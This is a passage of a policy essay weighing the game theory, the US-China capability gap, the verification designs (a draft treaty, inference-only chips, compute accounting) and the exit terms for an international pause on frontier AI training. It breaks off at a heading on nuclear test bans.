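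In this model, a lead has opposite effects on the two countries' willingness to join a mutual pause. If the leader would win 73 per cent of the time on equal terms, it joins once the harm from losing control exceeds about 0.4, but the follower joins only once that harm exceeds 2.8. The follower has little chance of winning if both sides are careful, so it gains more by taking less care. American export controls might therefore make the United States more willing to accept a mutual pause and China less willing.

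The threshold also depends on the value of second place. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold for equal countries would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore help a treaty as much as a large increase in fear would.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments expect increasing harm from losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order on AI and the founding of national AI safety institutes. The letter and the polls show what signatories and voters thought, but not what a president or a party secretary would give up to avoid the danger. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), a plain-language version of the argument by members of the same group, concedes that investment levels and competitive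 rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a less hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, partly because of how they set up the game. They assume that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, so each country can choose only between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. Both hurry if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying. Otherwise they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon expect countries to keep accelerating until they design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each government knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial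 General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

If the two governments lack common knowledge, a public appeal has an advantage over a private briefing because the rival government can see it too. But Chinese leaders learn little about what the White House believes from an appeal signed mostly by Americans, and American leaders learn even less from it about what the Politburo believes. A joint statement by official scientific advisers in both countries would do more to create common knowledge than a much larger number of signatures from one country.

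### A treaty that enforces itself

No world government can force the United States or China to keep a treaty. In 2003 the economist Scott Barrett argued that environmental treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make each country better off joining than staying out, and better off complying than cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether a pause in frontier AI could pass both tests.

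Gan models a "takeoff period" that runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in the leading country's programme. Gan takes these numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as an example rather than an estimate.

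The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 per cent in the example, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, then the follower closes an initial gap of G in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months. In the full model, which also lets research speed up over time, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

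A leader could therefore pause alone for up to 12 months before being overtaken. In the example, such a pause cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 if safety research continues. Milder unilateral limits can raise the worldwide risk. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers the chance of catastrophe there from 75 per cent to 65 when Gan ignores the follower, but raises the worldwide chance to 97 per cent when the follower is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most at the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most dangerous, and this lets the follower catch up.

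Most of these figures assume that the danger ends when either country completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can stop the other's programme. The model's case for a unilateral pause depends heavily on this assumption. If the follower carries on, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 29 per cent.

A mutual pause can last longer because neither country gains on the other. Under the same assumption about how the danger ends, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3 per cent. But each country would still prefer to advance in secret while the other waits. In Gan's example, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma: a successful breakout is worth 3.2 to a country, a mutual pause 2.5, a two-way race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6.

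The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout comes from the same formula as in the two-country game: (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Gan adds time and cost. The discovery has to come within the response window, the time a country has to act before its rival's gain becomes decisive. Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at a rate that depends on how much the countries spend. Deterrence requires a rate of about 0.032 discoveries a month with a 12-month window, and twice that with a window half as long.

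Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so it will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost of 27 for each unit of monitoring, that pays for at most 0.056 discoveries a month. Cooperation is possible only if this is enough to deter a breakout, which in the example requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. Even then, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, so an agreement could hold but the countries might not reach one.

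The time the follower would need to catch up after breaking out shrinks during the pause. Both countries stop improving their models, but Gan assumes that they keep adding chips, with total computing power doubling every six months, so a country that breaks out later has more computing power to use. The follower would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen model at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the gap between their models hasn't changed. The time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the burden of deterring a breakout would outweigh the countries' gains from the agreement.

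The month 18.9 result depends on assuming a planned pause of 36 months, equal stakes for both countries, no delay between discovering a breakout and responding, and a fixed 12-month window for the follower to respond to a breakout by the leader. In Gan's model, either of two changes makes cooperation last longer. If the treaty also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verify this, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. This assumes that matching cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 per cent to 6.8 and that verifying it adds no cost. Alternatively, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then the planned pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart before a cheat could catch up.

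The dates move a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched and verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The window for answering the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
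| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |

The window shrinks because computing power grows, whatever the exact numbers, though negotiators shouldn't plan a treaty around month 18.9. They could respond to the shrinking window by tightening inspection every year, scheduling an earlier restart or limiting new chips. Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, so he doesn't model a treaty that limits chips. PauseAI and MIRI both want controls on chips. By Gan's reasoning, these controls would enforce the pause when it began and also keep later cheating slow.

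Gan's cost of monitoring covers only money and effort, not the secrets inspectors might learn. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive in itself. In his example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little from breakout, and the leader would have less to fear from a pause.

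The date when cooperation fails also depends on governments' beliefs about risk. In the example, they expect a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. If they expected 30 per cent and nothing else changed, cooperation would need a window of 10.3 months under Gan's formulas and would fail before month 6. If they expected 50 per cent, a window of 4.9 months would be enough, and cooperation would last beyond month 24. Advocacy that made both governments more worried about a race could therefore prolong cooperation more than some improvements in inspection would.

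Above about 53 per cent, though, the agreement no longer holds. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Gan finds the same problem using the scenario's own risk estimates, which give a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4. If campaigners convince governments that any race means near-certain death, a treaty would need some other penalty for cheating, such as sanctions or sabotage.

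### How far apart the two countries are

Gan's six-month lead is close to most recent estimates. In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate of six to seven months by the research group Epoch AI, and suggested that the gap might grow to nine as the United States tightened access to chips. American companies are also making distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) harder. Distillation is one channel of diffusion in Gan's model, and halving diffusion there lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

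Other measures show a much smaller lead. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on a set of tests and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A few weeks later, the Artificial Analysis index cited by Tom's Hardware put the leading Chinese model at 47 and Anthropic's at 65. Different tests and newly released models explain much of the difference. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that one Chinese model, Kimi K3, fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September. A government that believes its rival is about to overtake it can usually find a ranking to support that belief.

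The difference in computing power is larger and easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, but they don't bring China near parity.

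Still, these shares make Gan's dates look optimistic. His follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would support, and gets the rest of its progress from diffusion. China has roughly a seventh of America's computing power. In Gan's model research output rises with the square root of computing power, so a seventh would support about 37 per cent of the leader's research. In his results for followers near that level, cooperation ends somewhere between months 2.5 and 8 unless monitoring becomes cheaper. The comparison is rough because neither country uses all its chips for frontier research, and China's are spread over many companies.

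Slower growth in computing power would push the date back again. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, not every six. China's own chip production may grow even more slowly if the country can't buy foreign memory.

China's position is stronger on energy. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues, without giving figures, that China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States. It also argues that China can connect data centres to the grid without a political fight. Local opposition in America blocked or delayed about 75 data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. China can't use that advantage fully while it is short of chips, but Chinese officials could reasonably expect their position to improve with time.

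### What each could win or lose

The military case for racing is that superintelligence might give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the ways this could happen. AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence good enough to neutralise the enemy's nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence had designed them. Others expect espionage to erode any lead.

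Even an unjustified fear of such an advantage makes a race more dangerous. States that expected a rival to become dominant have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues think a strike on data centres is hard to imagine between two nuclear powers in ordinary circumstances, but more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis because of its chip factories.

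*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military case for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race towards it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to cooperate if it could trust the other to cooperate too. The point about war is strong because it doesn't require leaders to believe that AI could escape human control. They only have to believe what advocates of racing already say about its military value, and expect the other side to believe it too.

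A pause at the frontier would forgo only part of AI's economic value, because existing models would stay in use. American companies would still have more to lose than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The American firms' high prices depend on having the best models, and they have raised money on the expectation of much better ones. China may care more about spreading cheap models through its industry, as a commenter on the KU Leuven essay argues. If so, it would lose relatively little from a limit on the most advanced training.

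Unlike a missile, which threatens mainly the enemy, an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both countries, whichever of them built it. This is the main reason a mutual limit could serve a selfish government. Chinese officials have warned publicly about AI's threats to security and governance, as The Korea Times notes. But their warnings cover many dangers besides loss of control, and a government worried mainly about fraud, unemployment or political stability has no particular reason to stop frontier training.

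### Would either country refuse?

The case that China would refuse depends on timing. The article in The Brussels Times argues that a slowdown now would lock in the American lead just as China's advantages were beginning to matter. Gan's payoffs leave out this objection because they give each country the same share of strategic control after a pause as it would expect from a race.

Dropping that assumption makes agreement much harder. Suppose China expects to get half of the control in a race, but only 45 per cent after a pause that preserves the American lead. Under Gan's formulas, cooperation then fails before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If China expects 40 per cent after a pause, no agreement is possible from the start, even if China fears catastrophe as much as Gan's example assumes.

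The objection is weaker if China's prospects in a race are worse than it thinks. Its main chip designer has less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, so China might fall further behind during a race that AI itself accelerates. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The evidence is mixed, since Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. But a trailing country that doubts it can win has good reason to accept a pause, as long as the pause doesn't leave it permanently behind.

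The United States might refuse because it expects to win. In the two-country game at p = 0.10, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning a two-way race gets 62 from racing and 40 from a mutual pause. No amount of verification would change its choice. It would prefer the pause only if it put the chance of catastrophe in a two-way race above about 22 per cent. The leader in Roussel's model is much more willing to agree, because it keeps its lead through the pause and can still win afterwards.

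Which country objects may therefore depend on the kind of pause proposed. If each country had to stop where it was, the United States would keep its lead and China would have more reason to refuse. If the treaty set a common ceiling, such as "nothing more capable than today's best model", China could catch up to it, and the United States would lose its advantage even if neither country cheated. PauseAI's demand is closer to a ceiling, while Amodei wants to combine pacing with measures that keep the American lead as large as possible. Beijing and Washington would value these two approaches very differently, although campaigners often treat both as steps towards the same agreement.

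The same conflict affects chip limits. Gan's reasoning favours a limit on new chips because it would keep the response window open, but the limit would also preserve an American advantage in computing power of about seven to one. China might ask to buy or build more chips in exchange, which would narrow the gap and make a later breakout faster. A promise to share the benefits of AI would avoid this problem, but China would have to believe that the United States would keep the promise once it no longer needed China's consent.

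The United States may also resist a limit because it never feels far enough ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her they wanted tighter export controls so that the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down comfortably. When she asked how large that lead had to be, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the problem is more psychological than technical, because Americans keep finding new signs that China is catching up, some of which have little to do with frontier AI. If she is right, a larger lead wouldn't make the United States more willing to agree, and Roussel's model implies that it would make China less willing.

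The self-interest case for a moratorium shows that racing isn't always a country's best choice. It doesn't show that either government now believes the risks are high enough to justify one, and their behaviour suggests they don't. Elections and company interests also affect decisions, and a model of two unified countries leaves them out. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American presidential cycle, which rewards decisions that bring quick benefits. A president might privately accept that a mutual pause was in the country's interest and still prefer to leave the negotiation to a successor.

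## Design studies of how a limit could be verified

In the models above, the chance of catching a cheat is an assumption. Other researchers have tried to work out what inspectors could detect.

To verify a limit on training, inspectors have to know where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Chips are the easiest of these to check, and research is the hardest because a few people with a few computers can do much of it.

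### The Scher draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed design, the full text of MIRI's treaty in fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, on which each would have a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work.

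Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft limits compute instead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could add at most 10²³ FLOP of training to existing models. Many of these models exceed the main limit, and some could not be recalled because they are freely available to download.

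The main limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Scher and colleagues set it this low to leave a margin for better algorithms and for uncertainty about where the danger starts.

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips but house them in declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move and their owners would use them remotely. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

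| Chips in the cluster (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls at about the time a cluster could first complete a forbidden run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, but they are visible to satellites, and governments already know where most of them are. The timetable is looser than the treaty text, under which countries have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared site. Scher and colleagues evidently expect the smallest clusters to take longer.

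They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A census would have to find those chips without reliable sales records, and American officials would probably doubt any Chinese register that left them out.

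New chips are easier to track. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap total production, which would help with the shrinking response window in Gan's model.

The technical body could use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check what the chips are doing. If it still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Training needs much more data to pass between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between chips so that a data centre can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones.

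### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, two years from now 16 chips could train in 81 days a model that would take them two years today. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

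Governments would enforce the ban with penalties, interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But a follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. This makes the task look much harder. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster the treaty would register, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

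A research ban could still help despite this finding. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips. Scher also expects criminal penalties to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, and sting operations. Some are not ready, and he thinks closer study might weaken the case for others.

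Automated AI research would also make a limit harder to verify. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI was not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence just by running, so the treaty could leave inference largely alone. By June 2026 Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. Inspectors would then also have to check what existing models were working on. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, similarly argues that waiting makes verification harder, because once catastrophically dangerous models exist, even small clusters that can run them need monitoring.

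### Enforcement and stages

A country that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to an undeclared site at 24 hours' notice. The executive council would have to approve it by consensus. Because the United States and China would both sit on the council, either could block an inspection of itself, which is a serious gap in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

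Punishment would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or seize chips, or bomb data centres, and the other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. Countries that never joined or had left would face the same threat. It might deter a small country, but it is much less believable between two nuclear powers, and a clause calling an air strike "protective" would probably not change how the target responded.

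Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Their illustrative path has six stages, starting with measures such as chip tracking, and the training limit takes effect only in the fourth. Countries then work on safety, and build superintelligence only in the last stage. They give no dates for the stages, and the halt might last decades.

They acknowledge that the plan's downsides include lost benefits from AI, a risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information and the end of the American lead. They think the design would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that new training methods could weaken it and no government yet has the political will to adopt it.

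### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, a detailed scenario, in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, describes the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, developers build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act.

Plan A is a scenario that depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, describes a series of "Mythos moments" in the late 2020s, named after an Anthropic model, that convince American officials they are losing control of events. Their analysts tell them that China would continue if the United States slowed down alone, so they seek a deal. The timetable thus relies on shocks that frighten officials enough to change policy but still leave time to negotiate.

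News reports differ on how strict the plan is. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal to slow everything down, while Semafor called it a temporary pause on frontier research and reported that supporters of faster AI had already criticised it. The difference matters for verification. If a treaty bans large training runs, one undeclared run proves a violation. Under a treaty that allows development at an agreed speed, inspectors also have to judge whether the permitted work is going too fast.

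*Total research transparency would be nice*, Planned Obsolescence's response to Plan A, argues that openness about research could let people learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. But it would also help the country that is behind catch up, which China might welcome and the United States might see as giving away its lead.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out a plan that needs no foreign inspectors. It argues that the US government could already order American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. The first step would be a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those used only inside the companies. The US could therefore restrain its own companies long before it can verify what Chinese companies are doing.

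### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years that would depend less on monitoring how chips are used. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available.

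Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus. Fithian estimated that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and said it would be very hard to disguise work on that scale as something else. He also said that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China.

The chip supply chain gives governments further control. In a Mint article with the economist Barry Eichengreen, the two point out that ASML's most advanced machines need mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss, and that shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips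 today, and that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

Inference-only chips already exist, but on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto company Taalas with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model permanently built into its circuits. That model has eight billion parameters, and one with a trillion would be 125 times as large. Companies have had little reason to build such chips because new models replace old ones so quickly, but a pause would remove that problem. The HC1 also needs no high-bandwidth memory, so if larger models can run the same way, continued production of that memory would be a warning sign.

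But until the new chips arrive, governments would have to register the old ones and check that nobody was training on them. In its early years, a hardwired pause would therefore have much the same problems as the Scher draft. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the pause might fail without a thorough census. They also warn that leaders may lack patience, that factories would need strict monitoring, and that companies with approved models could become protected monopolies. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

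The proposal looks easier to verify than the Scher draft mainly because the violations it is meant to detect are much larger. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would exceed the Scher limit in three hours. Four months of training on that many chips would use about a thousand times as much compute as the limit allows, even if OpenAI's chips were no faster than H100s.

Better algorithms would erode this advantage. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a model like Astra would need only about 1,200 chips after four years and two after ten. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could find a site with roughly 1,200 chips. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers couldn't test their ideas on large clusters, and an evader who wanted to pass the frontier would need more chips than these estimates. Still, the figures show why Eichengreen,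 Fithian and Holliday say the length of the pause depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. A ten-year pause may need limits on research as well as on chips.

### What is ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the available methods and found that most needed years of research. They were still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras don't need a chip that securely reports its own location.

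Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

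The three layers that depend on people could start soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Ready now, if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Little preparation needed, but uncertain results (Baker and colleagues) |
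| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now (*How to Catch a GPU*) |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| A secure device added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five years of development, then production or retrofitting (Scher and colleagues) |

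Several weak layers of verification can together make detection likely. If each of the three human layers had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they worked independently, together they would expose it 66 per cent of the time. Six such layers would reach 88 per cent. In the two-country game above, a 66 per cent chance of exposure would deter cheating if governments put the danger of a lone race at 20 per cent, but not at 5 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and the layers are not fully independent, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

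All the estimates of development time assume that someone does the work. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring chips since an estimate published more than a year earlier, so they still expected development to take two to five years from the time of writing.

### Inspections and secrets

States may reject even verification methods that work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it needs. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival copy, plan around or attack its weapons. If the least intrusive inspection that would satisfy one side reveals more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach a deal, even if both would prefer fewer arms.

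This problem is acute for AI. The code and data that would prove a company's training run was legal may also be its most valuable secrets, and a data centre may handle military work alongside commercial work. A rival could also use a register of chips to choose targets for an attack. Scher and colleagues favour consolidating chips partly because this makes them easier to disable, which should deter cheating, but a general responsible for protecting those chips might oppose an agreement for the same reason.

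The main technical remedy is to let inspectors learn only whether a rule was broken. In one version, which reviewers call compute accounting, a company declares every job its chips have run. A data centre that both countries trust reruns a random sample of the jobs, and sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. If 1 per cent of the declarations were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, so inspectors would not need to see most of the work. But researchers still have to learn how to spot jobs designed to fool the test, and neither country yet has a data centre that the other would trust.

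Checking a limit on the speed of connections between chips would reveal even less, because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Scher and colleagues would also let sensitive sites have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, and their draft forbids inspectors from taking data away. An AI system might review a company's code and report only violations, though both sides would have to trust it not to make mistakes or be tricked.

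The hardwired pause avoids part of the problem because inspectors would mostly examine how a chip is made. But a company that wanted its model built into a chip would have to give the factory the model's parameters. If Plan A included full transparency about research, it would expose the most.

The methods available today are mostly intrusive, and those that would best protect secrets need more development. A government that wanted a treaty this year would have to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, probably with some access to code. Baker and colleagues' research programme could therefore make an agreement more acceptable even if it didn't raise the chance of catching a cheat.

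### How an agreement would end

Governments will also want to know how they could get out of an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified when the whole treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered what happens if one country wants to leave early.

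Finke argues that a condition for lifting an AI limit should track the real danger, but that governments must also be able to agree on whether it has been met. These aims conflict. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI is safe. A council of experts could judge safety better, but a government might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by the council's view. The superintelligence statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" would have the same problem, because somebody would have to decide which scientists counted and what they had to agree on.

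Finke recommends a five-year agreement that would apply the limit from the start and leave the conditions for relaxing it until later. A new organisation would use the five years to propose those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This avoids an early argument that might prevent any treaty. But a country that wanted to resume racing could end the treaty by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing the extension.

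Countries could also leave early in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A signatory that gave notice when building began would be free to train by the time the outsider could start. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, and notes that better chip monitoring would change the calculation.

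The Scher draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. Before leaving, a country would also have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Finke's short notice period protects members from countries outside the agreement, while the longer one protects them from a departing member. For an agreement between the United States and China, a departing member seems the greater danger, because each country already has the data centres and could start training as soon as the notice period ended. But neither is likely to sign a treaty that would make it surrender its AI industry in order to leave. They might accept, at most, a long notice period during which inspections continue.

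### What a checkable plan does for a demand

A demand with a workable inspection plan should be more credible to people who already want a limit but doubt that it could hold. Finke reports, for example, that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Fithian likewise assumes that whether governments want to pause would depend on whether they could check that the other side had paused. An advocate who can explain how inspectors would count chips in China also has an answer for politicians like Vance, who reject a pause because China might not join it.

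A plan won't persuade someone who thinks the danger is small, and the details may put that person off. The Scher draft includes Chinese inspectors in Texas, criminal penalties for research and air strikes on data centres, none of which appear in the slogan "Pause AI". Spelling out these measures helps negotiators, who would have to face the questions anyway, but it also gives opponents specific things to attack. A campaign that cites the draft as proof that a ban is possible will have to defend those measures.

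It is less clear whether early demands speed up the tools, and they seem to have encouraged papers about verification more than they have advanced the equipment. Scher and colleagues present their draft treaty as showing what the 2025 superintelligence statement could mean in practice, so at least one public appeal gave designers something to work from. But MIRI already wanted a ban and might have written a treaty without the statement. More than two years after the 2023 letter, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure monitoring chips.

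An official could reasonably dismiss a demand for an immediate treaty that relied on chips nobody has built, but that objection doesn't apply to a treaty that relied on human inspectors or to a request for money to develop verification tools. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the American defence research agency DARPA could fund the work, and that companies could volunteer for trials. None of this needs China's consent or commits anyone to a limit. If campaigners' demands led to such funding, they would make an agreement more likely even if every government rejected the pause.

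Scher and Thiergart think that effective verification could prompt agreements, as it has before, which is a reason to build the tools before governments ask for them. It is a weaker reason for campaigners to wait, because verification gets harder each year as algorithms improve and more chips are produced. Inspectors then have to detect smaller numbers of chips while keeping track of a larger total. Tools designed for the AI of 2026 might not be ready until 2030 and might be inadequate by then.

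## Historical evidence from earlier campaigns, moratoria and treaties

Governments have limited dangerous technologies before, sometimes after large public campaigns. The nuclear cases are the closest parallel to AI, because they needed agreement between two rivals that distrusted each other. They are also the best documented, since historians can now read much of what officials told each other in private.

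### The campaign against nuclear testing

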